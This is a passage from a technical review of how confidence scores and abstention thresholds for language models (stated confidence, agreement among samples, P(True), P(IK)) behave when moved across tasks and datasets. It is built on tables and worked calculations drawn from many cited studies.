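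The training questions involved addition and subtraction. One test set covered multiplication and division, which was harder for GPT-3. The other contained questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65% across these tasks and 21% across the training tasks.

The researchers compared the stated percentages with a baseline that gives every answer a single confidence level chosen to fit the training questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

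| Test questions | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, constant | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 0.220 | 0.341 | 16.4 | 31.1 |
| Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.153 | 19.0 | 8.5 |

GPT-3 stated higher confidence on the easier questions and clearly beat the constant, but it remained underconfident, so a threshold chosen on the training questions would have withheld too many right answers. Kamath and colleagues had found overconfidence. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to their new questions being easier than the training questions, whereas earlier studies had mostly moved to harder ones. In both cases the scores stayed too close to the level that suited the original questions.

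Reversing the training set made this worse. After training on multiplication and division, GPT-3 had a calibration error of 41 points on the questions with several correct answers, and its Brier score rose to 0.363. Targets above 50% had been rare in training, but most of the new tasks required them. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model produced only percentages it had seen in training. If so, a threshold above the highest of those percentages would withhold every answer, however easy the questions were.

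All of these tests used only short arithmetic questions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that content and format changed little. The results are therefore better evidence about changes in difficulty than about changes in subject.

### One cutoff on five tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tested self-evaluation across more varied tasks, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The five tasks were trivia (TriviaQA), filling in the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school-level math word problems (GSM8K) and writing short programs (HumanEval). Their self-evaluation score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that the method can't be used on many closed models because it requires this probability.

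When the fixed prompt contained no examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, though it still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have withheld almost none of them.

The researchers then put 20 worked examples from the same task into the prompt. Calibration became reasonably good, while AUROC, which measures ranking, improved less. The examples mainly corrected the scale of the score, which matters most for a fixed threshold.

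Kadavath and colleagues next kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. On all five tasks, the largest model's retained answers were more accurate than its full set of answers. This advantage tended to grow with model size. Their chart of accuracies does not show how many answers passed the cutoff, so the loss of coverage is unclear.

A single cutoff of 0.5 helped on five tasks, but the experiment did not test whether a threshold tuned on one task transfers to others. The cutoff was not tuned on any of the tasks, and each task supplied 20 labelled examples of its own. Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.5 for a calibrated score when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. The experiment therefore supports keeping the threshold fixed and recalibrating the score for each task, which still requires some labels. This approach may not suit long answers, because the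 fixed prompt seemed to work better than the 20 examples on the word problems and the programs.

A shorter experiment in the same study needed no separate correction for each task. Kadavath and colleagues took a version of their model that had received further training on human preferences, and its probabilities were badly calibrated. Adjusting the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired them on three different evaluations. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 works like this:

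new odds = (old odds)^(1/2.5)

The temperature correction lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%. If the same correction works on all three evaluations, an uncorrected 99% must correspond to roughly the same accuracy in each. An operator could then leave the scores as they are and set a higher threshold. A threshold can still transfer well if the scores are miscalibrated in the same way in both domains. Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that one temperature cannot fix.

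### Predicting which questions a model can answer

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues also trained their model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target.

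P(IK) comes from an extra output layer, or head, that reads the model's internal activations, so it is not a black-box signal. The researchers trained the head and the rest of the model together. They had first tried having the model state its confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments on unfamiliar tasks.

In one version, all the training questions came from TriviaQA. A second version added LAMBADA, arithmetic and a set of Python programming tasks. Neither included GSM8K. For the AUROC and Brier scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct.

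| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

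After training on trivia alone, the model was better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions (AUROC 0.928 against 0.864). But its Brier score, which also reflects calibration, was worse on arithmetic.

AUROC and the Brier score can diverge widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and scores 0.5 on each of those and 0.1 on the other 20. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but the Brier score is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.202. With a threshold of 0.6 taken from another task, the model would withhold all 100 answers, whereas a threshold of 0.3 would let it give only the 80 it knows. Kadavath and colleagues found that the trivia-trained models, like this invented one, were generally underconfident on other tasks.

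On LAMBADA both the ranking and the scale were poor. A model that always reported 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, because each report would be 0.5 away from the outcome. The trained model's Brier score was 0.431 because it gave low scores to almost every question, including those it could answer. For instance, if it could have answered 65% of the questions and gave every question a score of 0.2, its Brier score would have been 0.65 × 0.64 + 0.35 × 0.04, or 0.43.

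A threshold of 0.5 carried over from trivia would probably have withheld most of the LAMBADA answers. Lowering it would have restored coverage, but with an AUROC of 0.606, the system would still have separated known questions from unknown ones poorly.

Adding tasks to the training set improved every row of the table, but the gains on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python are no longer evidence of transfer, because the model had now trained on questions of the same kind. GSM8K still tests transfer, and there AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and calibration improved. The remaining error on GSM8K changed from mostly underconfidence in the model trained on trivia to overconfidence in the model trained on four tasks.

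If an operator took the scores at face value, the first model would withhold too many answers and the second would let through too many wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues do not identify the cause. Training on arithmetic may have taught the model to give high scores to questions containing numbers, so that the harder word problems received them too. More varied training data reduced the error but did not make its direction predictable.

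The improvement in the GSM8K Brier score from 0.200 to 0.121 is less impressive than it looks because, as Kadavath and colleagues warn, questions the model gets wrong dominate this score. A model that answered only 10% of questions correctly could get a Brier score of 0.09 by reporting 10% confidence for every question, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Tuned thresholds and consultation between models

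By 2024, researchers were directly comparing black-box signals for deciding when a model should abstain. Feng and colleagues tested thresholds on the agreement rate among five reasoned answers and on the model's stated confidence, using three models and four datasets. They tuned each threshold on held-out labelled questions from the test dataset, and argued that relying on such questions could harm performance in other domains.

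Two methods, Cooperate and Compete, use consultation between models instead of a tuned threshold. In Cooperate, several models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model reads the comments and accepts or rejects the answer. In Compete, the system abstains if rival arguments usually change the first model's answer. One of these methods had the highest accuracy among answered questions in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

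That comparison leaves out how many questions each method answered. Feng and colleagues also report effective reliability, which is the number of right answers given minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all questions. Coverage follows from the two figures:

coverage = effective reliability ÷ (2 × accuracy among answered questions − 1)

The next table applies this formula to their results for ChatGPT. Each cell gives coverage first and selective error second.

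| Dataset | Agreement rate | Stated confidence | Compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80%, 23% | 99%, 31% | 34%, 5% |
| Knowledge Crosswords (puzzles about linked facts) | 79%, 36% | 100%, 40% | 5%, 13% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73%, 25% | 100%, 33% | 20%, 6% |
| Propaganda (tactics in news articles) | 79%, 60% | 13%, 56% | 18%, 39% |

Compete made far fewer errors but answered far fewer questions. A higher threshold on the agreement rate might have reduced errors too, so the table cannot show which method ranks answers better.

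Although each threshold was tuned on labelled questions from the dataset it was used on, the results varied widely. With stated confidence, the system almost never abstained on three datasets and withheld 87% of its answers on the fourth. The tuning rule explains part of this, because it counts a wrong answer given and a right answer withheld as equally bad and isn't designed to hold the error rate constant. When the signal is weak, the rule favours answering everything if most answers are right and abstaining if most are wrong.

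Compete also has the problem of a fixed threshold, because it abstains when the answer changes in at least two of three trials, a cutoff set in advance. Across the four datasets, its coverage ranged from 5% to 34% and its selective error from 5% to 39%.

Feng and colleagues also measured how closely each method's abstention score matched how often abstaining was the right decision. For the small open model Mistral-7B, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.17 on MMLU to 0.38 on Propaganda, and that of the agreement rate ranged from 0.21 to 0.34. These differences suggest that the same score corresponded to different probabilities that abstaining was right on different datasets, though an average error does not show whether a threshold would produce too many abstentions or too few.

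Feng and colleagues tested transfer directly only with a different technique. They trained ChatGPT to reply that it lacked the knowledge to answer whenever its own answer would have been wrong. When they trained on one dataset or model and tested on another, abstain accuracy (the share of questions on which the decision to answer or abstain was right) dropped by as much as 33.8%. They take this as a general warning about held-out data. But retraining a model changes far more than moving a cutoff does, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much abstain accuracy would fall when a threshold is transferred.

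Compete's abstain accuracy on MMLU ranged from 25% to 87.5% across the 57 subjects, with the same rule and the same model, Mistral-7B. The test had only 1,000 questions, or fewer than 18 per subject on average, so chance probably accounts for some of that spread.

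## How agreement and stated confidence are distributed on different questions

The figures from Feng and colleagues suggest that answers with the same score can be more likely to be correct on one dataset than on another. Several 2026 studies measured scores on more than one kind of question, with newer models and far more samples. None tuned a threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another, but their figures show what effect a given cutoff would have on each set.

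### Agreement on science questions and competition mathematics

Ding analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Half came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The other half came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers, drawing 50 samples each time they asked a model a question. In the table, each set of 50 samples is one entry, and the majority answer counts as the model's answer.

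| Model | Mean agreement, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA | Mean agreement, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | GPQA entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.39 | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.46 | 24% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.61 | 44% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.46 | 17% | 77% | 48% |

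With an agreement threshold of 0.8, GPT-4.1 would answer 77% of the GPQA entries. On AIME, where its mean agreement is 0.46, it would answer at most 56%, because a larger share of entries at 0.8 or above would make the mean higher than that. The true share is probably well below 56%, since that limit assumes that the remaining entries each had 50 different answers.

Some of this drop is appropriate, since GPT-4.1 answered only 17% of the AIME entries correctly. But its agreement exceeded its accuracy by 41 percentage points on GPQA and by 29 on AIME, so subtracting a constant that suits GPQA would overcorrect the AIME scores.

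On GPQA, a threshold of 0.8 lowers GPT-4.1's error rate only slightly, from 52% of all answers to 48% of those that pass. These figures imply that 83% of the right answers and 71% of the wrong ones pass. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the corresponding shares are 73% and 39%.

Agreement was much lower on AIME than on GPQA, but it correlated more strongly with correctness. The rank correlation was 0.31 on AIME and 0.20 on GPQA for GPT-4.1, and 0.52 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini. Because agreement is lower on AIME, a threshold of 0.8 taken from GPQA would withhold most AIME answers, and a lower threshold would make better use of the signal.

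Some of the agreement on GPQA comes from the order of the options. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 of the questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Shuffling the options cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The majority answer had the same content across the orders for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

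The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain because there are so few questions. Still, a model that favours certain option positions will tend to repeat the same letter even when it doesn't know the answer, which raises its agreement rate. AIME questions have no options, so this bias doesn't raise agreement on them.

Checking the answer with another company's model does not reliably expose these errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 often shared GPT-4.1's wrong answers, and Ding found the same with two larger Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of the 14 questions that both missed (71%, compared with 38% expected by chance). Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%, compared with 27%), a difference that could be due to chance. The models also tended to agree with themselves on these shared errors, so a high threshold would not have caught most of them.

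All four models missed six of the 46 questions in this comparison. On one of the six, every model chose D, but the answer key gives B. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make the models look more confidently wrong than they are.

The course participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated one comparison with recorded versions from April 2025, using 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's (0.89 against 0.82), although both models were right 48% of the time. The repeat did not cover AIME, so the contrast between the two kinds of question still depends on the participants' runs. The main study also left out models trained to reason before they answer, which are now common.

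### How often wrong answers coincide

A threshold on agreement works best when a model's wrong answers scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with the collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n is the number of wrong answers to a question and nₐ is the number of times that wrong answer a appears, then:

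collision index = sum over all wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is wrong six times, giving 12 four times, 15 once and 20 once. The index is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from open models on five question sets. The models included two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage. The table gives the average index for each, over the questions with at least two wrong answers.

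| Question set | Answer format | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | free answer | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | free answer | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | free answer | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
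| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 10 options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Four other models, from the Gemma-3 and Olmo-3 families, also had a higher index on both multiple-choice sets than on MATH-500. For the larger Olmo-3 model, the difference was only one or two points on a 100-point scale.

Some wrong answers coincide because there are few options to choose from, but this explains only part of the difference. A model that picked evenly among the wrong options would have an index of 0.33 on GPQA, which has three, and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has nine. Yet the measured values on the two sets are nearly the same. One plausible reason is that exam writers choose wrong options that look right, so models, like students, repeatedly pick the same ones.

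Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain it either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a different index of agreement on wrong answers and finds that it averages 0.19 higher on GPQA than on AIME. GPQA was easier for the models, but within each set the index did not rise or fall steadily with accuracy. The evidence comes from only eight combinations of model, prompt and question set, and the ranges for GPQA and AIME partly overlap.

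The binomial distribution shows how much scatter affects the results of a fixed threshold. Suppose a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question, and its other samples are spread over many different answers. The next table gives the probability that this wrong answer reaches an agreement rate of 0.8.

| Samples needed for an agreement rate of 0.8 | Mistake has a 40% chance per sample | Mistake has a 70% chance per sample |
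|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 9% | 53% |
| 8 of 10 | 1% | 38% |
| 40 of 50 | almost never | 8% |

With ten samples, a mistake that the model makes 70% of the time is about 30 times as likely to pass the threshold as one it makes 40% of the time. If the other samples are all different, the collision index is about 0.49 at 70% and 0.16 at 40%. Qwen3's measured values on AIME and MATH-500 are roughly within this range, and its values on multiple-choice questions are higher.

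The number of samples also changes the result. An operator who tuned a threshold of 0.8 with 50 samples per question and then drew only five to save money would accept far more repeated mistakes, even on the same questions.

Suppose that a model has a 90% chance per sample of giving the right answer on half the questions. It lacks the knowledge to answer the other half, and on each of those it gives one wrong answer more often than any other. With ten samples and an agreement threshold of 0.8, the system correctly answers 93% of the first half. If the most common wrong answer has a 40% chance per sample, coverage is 47% and selective error is 1.3%. If it has a 70% chance, coverage rises to 66% and selective error to 29%, although the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

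Althoubi also tested reasoning models, which Ding's main study did not include. Turning on reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons in the table, with the model's weights unchanged. Since a model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, the index is averaged over different questions in the two settings. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both settings gave at least two wrong answers. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions, although the individual differences were often small enough to be due to chance.

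Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Fewer answers are therefore wrong when reasoning is on, but the wrong ones are more likely to pass a threshold on agreement.

### The guessing ceiling

Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any signal can rank answers, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the chance of guessing right, the share of questions the model knows is:

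K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Known answers make up K/a of the right answers, and lucky guesses make up the other (1 − K)c/a. A perfect signal would put every known answer above every wrong one. It could not tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs come out in the right order only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore:

ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Google's Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions where it chose an option. With c = 0.25, the formula implies that it knew 18% of the answers and that 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The AUROC of its agreement rate therefore has a ceiling of 0.735, and the measured value was 0.605. On MMLU-Pro, where the same model was 73% accurate and a guess has only a 10% chance of being right, the ceiling is 0.98 and the measured value was 0.867. On free-answer questions, c is close to zero, so the ceiling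 is close to 1.

The same assumptions set a minimum for selective error. If Gemma-3-12B answered only the 18% of GPQA questions it could answer without guessing, it would make no errors. To reach 30% coverage, it would have to guess on another 12% of the questions. Three-quarters of those guesses would be wrong, so selective error would be 30% even with a perfect confidence signal. An operator who had seen few errors at 30% coverage on free-answer questions could not get the same result on GPQA with any threshold.

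The measured AUROC was 0.09 to 0.27 below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice set, so guessing is not the only weakness. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge, such as ruling out one option, would make the true ceiling lower than the formula's estimate.

Althoubi found that agreement also ranked answers less well on the other four question sets combined than on MATH-500. Its AUROC was lower by 0.09 to 0.17 for seven of the eight models (counting Qwen3 with and without reasoning separately) and higher by 0.007 for the eighth. The AUROC of response length, another signal that requires only text, was lower by 0.08 to 0.22 for all eight.

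Two of the four other sets are multiple-choice, so the guessing ceiling accounts for some of the fall. Combining the sets may account for more of it, since agreement is much higher on GPQA than on AIME. Setting separate thresholds for the two formats would help with the effect of combining the sets, but not with the guessing ceiling.

### Scores that bunch at the top

Agreement has a further weakness at the top of its scale. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers are spread across groups that share a meaning. Semantic entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing, which is also when the agreement rate is 1.

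For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, many right answers and many wrong ones had an entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Phillips and colleagues used one part of a biomedical dataset to set thresholds for Ministral 8B at a range of target error rates, then tested them on another part. At strict targets, the actual error stayed well above the target, so thresholds can fail even when the kind of question stays the same.

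Stated confidence is even more concentrated on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100* (also circulated as *Rescaling confidence*), asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's most common number accounted for 36% to 68% of its answers, and its three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92%. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68%.

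These clusters make fine adjustments impossible. If an operator using GPT-5.2 raised the threshold from 95 to 96, coverage would drop by 42 percentage points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, even the strictest threshold, 100, lets through 68% of the answers, and 21% of those are wrong. An operator who needed an error rate of 10% could not reach it by raising the threshold.

The accuracy of answers given with a frequently stated confidence value can also vary between datasets. According to Dai and Wang, GPT-5.2's answers with a stated confidence of 95 were right 89% of the time on MMLU (exam questions), 85% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 81% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The model stated 95 about equally often on each, for 41% to 43% of its answers.

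Those accuracy figures should be treated with caution. For each of the six models, accuracy at the confidence value it states most often falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by another four from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, which would be very unlikely in real measurements. Overall accuracy on GSM8K, between 62% and 78%, is also surprisingly low for recent models. The figures are more useful for illustrating the risk than for estimating its size.

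Cacioli (2026) also found that stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, which tested seven small open models on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 92% of their answers, although they got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never gave a number below 50%.

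The AUROC in Cacioli's tests was still slightly above chance, at 0.53 to 0.68, because the few lower scores were somewhat informative. For most models, though, a threshold above 95 would have to divide a group containing about nine in ten answers. Asking for one of ten phrases instead of a number did not help, because five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Cacioli used a single short prompt for each format and no random sampling, so a more elaborate prompt might produce a more useful spread.

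Models do not necessarily state lower confidence on harder questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models with an accuracy of 16% to 29% on MMLU-Pro stated an average confidence 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, which implies an average confidence of at least about 76%. If an operator chose a confidence threshold of 70% using easy questions, where most confident answers are right, such a model would probably still answer most of the hard ones.

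More capable models also state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents built on models from six leading labs. The agents gave 167 wrong answers, stating a confidence of 80 or above for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15. Abstaining below 80 would have prevented little more than a quarter of the errors.

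In a new domain, a model may also fail to state its confidence in the requested form. Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for a numerical confidence score on 50 GPQA questions and 50 AIME questions, and got a usable score for 39 of the GPQA questions but only three of the AIME questions. The average stated confidence on AIME was 0.92, although the model got most of those questions wrong. An operator needs a rule for handling missing scores, and on AIME that rule would apply to almost every question.

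### One cutoff on three judging tasks

A cutoff can also behave differently from task to task for reasons other than bunching. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) applied the same cutoffs to three tasks using a score with a much finer scale. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, chooses between given options and returns a probability for each. The score is the probability of the chosen option. It isn't strictly a black-box signal, but a threshold acts on it in the same way.

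In the first task, Jev decided whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct. In the second, it chose the better of two responses to a user, and in the third it rated a single response from 1 to 5. The questions and responses were in many languages. Each cell gives accuracy among the judgments that passed the threshold, followed by coverage.

| Threshold | Checking an answer | Choosing the better response | Rating a response |
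|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6%, 100% | 74.6%, 100% | 35.9%, 100% |
| 0.70 | 94.9%, 81.7% | 78.7%, 82.1% | 46.9%, 30.5% |
| 0.90 | 98.5%, 47.0% | 84.0%, 53.1% | 62.9%, 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 99.2%, 28.0% | 86.7%, 38.2% | 69.3%, 1.7% |

At a threshold of 0.70, Jev kept 82% of its judgments on each of the first two tasks, checking answers and comparing responses. The selective error was 5% for checking answers and 21% for comparing responses. An operator who carried the threshold over from the first task to the second would see no change in coverage, even though the error had roughly quadrupled.

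If the probabilities were calibrated, at least 95% of the judgments that passed a threshold of 0.95 would be right. This held only for checking answers. On the other two tasks, Jev was overconfident at the top of its scale, by at least 8 points on one and 26 points on the other.

Low base accuracy explains much of the poor result for ratings. The threshold of 0.95 multiplied the ratio of right to wrong judgments by about 14 when Jev checked answers, by 2.2 when it compared responses and by 4 when it rated them. So the threshold improved the ratio more for ratings than for comparisons, but the ratings started from an accuracy of only 36%. That accuracy may be low partly because Liu and colleagues counted any difference from the human rating as an error, even a 4 in place of a 5.

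The number of options also matters, as it does for agreement. With five possible ratings, the chosen one can have a probability as low as 0.2, so fewer judgments reach a high cutoff. To reach 85% accuracy, an operator would need no threshold when Jev checks answers and one between 0.90 and 0.95 when it compares responses. For ratings, even a threshold of 0.95 leaves accuracy well below 85%, and it discards more than 98% of the judgments.

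## Experiments that move a threshold from one question set to another

Two of the studies below tuned a threshold for a black-box signal on one set of questions and tested it on another. Both used long factual answers, from which a system can delete or soften individual claims. For short answers, the evidence comes from fixed cutoffs and from calibration on several datasets.

### How far a threshold drifts when the questions stay the same

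Some drift is unavoidable even within one dataset, because samples of questions differ. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift for a system that stops a model partway through a mathematics problem when success looks unlikely. The system's signal is not black-box, because a small network estimates the chance of a right answer from the model's internal activations. Sampling noise affects black-box thresholds too, so the result is still a useful baseline.

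The researchers split each test set into random halves, 20 times for each of five training runs. They chose the threshold that gave an intended abstention rate on one half, then measured the abstention rate on the other half. On average, the measured rate differed from the intended rate by less than 1.2 percentage points for both models and both datasets (GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems).

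The same abstention rate can leave very different error rates on different datasets. When Phi-3, a small open model, abstained on 90% of the questions, about 1% of its remaining answers were wrong on GSM8K and 36% on OlympiadBench. Each threshold was set on the dataset where it was used, so the gap comes from how hard the problems are and how well the confidence signal ranks the answers.

Davidov and colleagues also tested the network and thresholds from each dataset on the other. Selective accuracy at each abstention rate stayed close to that of a system trained on the target dataset, so the ranking of answers transferred well. They do not report how much the abstention rates changed. Phi-3 solves 87% of GSM8K and 16% of OlympiadBench, so a threshold that withheld a tenth of the GSM8K answers would probably have withheld far more of the OlympiadBench answers.

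Luo and colleagues also tuned and tested their threshold in the same domain, although they trained the model in another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general questions from HotpotQA, then set a threshold on its stated confidence for MedQA, a collection of four-option questions from medical exams. They used 1,272 MedQA questions to choose the threshold and another 1,273 to test it.

The target was 75% accuracy, compared with 57% to 59% without abstention. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

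| What the training rewarded | Threshold | Right answers, tuning questions | Right answers, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and calibrated confidence | 0.95 | 17 of 21 (81.0%) | 13 of 18 (72.2%) |
| Higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | 1.0 | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 30 of 38 (78.9%) |

A third version, which the researchers rewarded only for right answers, never reached the target. Even at a stated confidence of 1.0, its answers were right only 67% of the time.

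The samples in the table are too small to show that one threshold held and the other failed. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 49% to 88% for 13 of 18 and 64% to 89% for 30 of 38. One more correct answer among the 18 would have given 78%, which meets the target. At such low coverage, more than a thousand labelled questions yield only a few dozen answers from which to estimate the error rate.

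### Consistency scores on long answers

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, moved thresholds between two collections of long answers, one of biographies and one of facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, human nerves and mountains. The test used answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, which the researchers split into sentences and, separately, into single claims. Another model checked each piece against the matching Wikipedia article.

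The signals are similar to the agreement rate. The simplest, called entailment, uses ten more answers to the same prompt. A separate language model estimates how likely each of these answers is to imply the claim, and the score is the average of those estimates. Closeness centrality links each claim to the sampled answers that support it and scores the claim by how near it is to the other claims and answers in the resulting network. Another group of signals comes from turning each claim or sentence into a question, asking the model that question several times, and comparing the replies.

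Bouchard and colleagues tuned each threshold to maximise F1, a score that combines the accuracy of the claims kept with the share of right claims kept:

F1 = 2 × right claims kept ÷ (all claims kept + all right claims)

If the system keeps every answer, F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the accuracy before filtering. The table includes this figure for comparison, calculated from the accuracy on each full collection, so it may be slightly off for the half used for testing.

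| Signal | Biographies: own threshold | Biographies: transferred | Biographies: keep everything | Science and geography: own threshold | Science and geography: transferred | Science and geography: keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
| Claims, closeness centrality | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Claims, replies that do not contradict | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
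| Sentences, entailment | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| Sentences, entailment by best-matching sentence | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.699 | 0.666 | 0.702 |
| Sentences, similarity of replies | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.702 |

The transferred thresholds lost at most 0.028 on claims and 0.049 on sentences. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that operators can reuse a threshold in a new domain with minimal loss if they keep the same signal.

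The comparison with keeping everything weakens that conclusion. On the science and geography questions, no threshold did better than keeping everything, even when it was tuned on those questions. On the biographies, five of the six signals did better than keeping everything when they used a threshold tuned on them, but only two clearly did with a transferred threshold. Closeness centrality retained about 40% of its gain, and the similarity of replies retained about 70%. Entailment, the simple signal that Bouchard and colleagues recommend as a default, did no better with a transferred threshold than with none.

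F1 is also a forgiving target because it favors a low threshold. Keeping one more claim adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator, where q is the chance that the claim is right. F1 therefore rises whenever q is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.844, the best policy keeps any claim with more than a 42% chance of being right. Most claims meet that standard, since 69% of those in the biographies and 73% of those on science and geography were right. An operator who wanted 90% accuracy would need a much higher threshold, and the F1 results do not show how well that threshold would transfer.

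F1 also does not determine coverage or selective error. If 686 of 1,000 claims are right, as in the biographies, keeping all 1,000 (100% coverage) gives an F1 of 0.814 and an error of 31%. Keeping 630 (63% coverage), of which 535 are right, gives nearly the same F1, 0.813, but an error of 15%.

Accuracy was similar in the two collections, but the AUROC of entailment on Llama 4's claims was 0.79 for biographies and 0.67 for science and geography. At an equal coverage well below 100%, the system would therefore tend to make more errors on the science and geography questions, even though a larger share of those claims was correct before any abstention.

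### Why a threshold does not fit another signal

Bouchard and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and moved each threshold from one signal to another. The next table gives F1 for sentences. Each row shows the signal that supplied the threshold, and each column shows the signal that used it.

| Signal that supplied the threshold | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: best match | Biographies: similarity of replies | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: best match | Science and geography: similarity of replies |
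|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.625 | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
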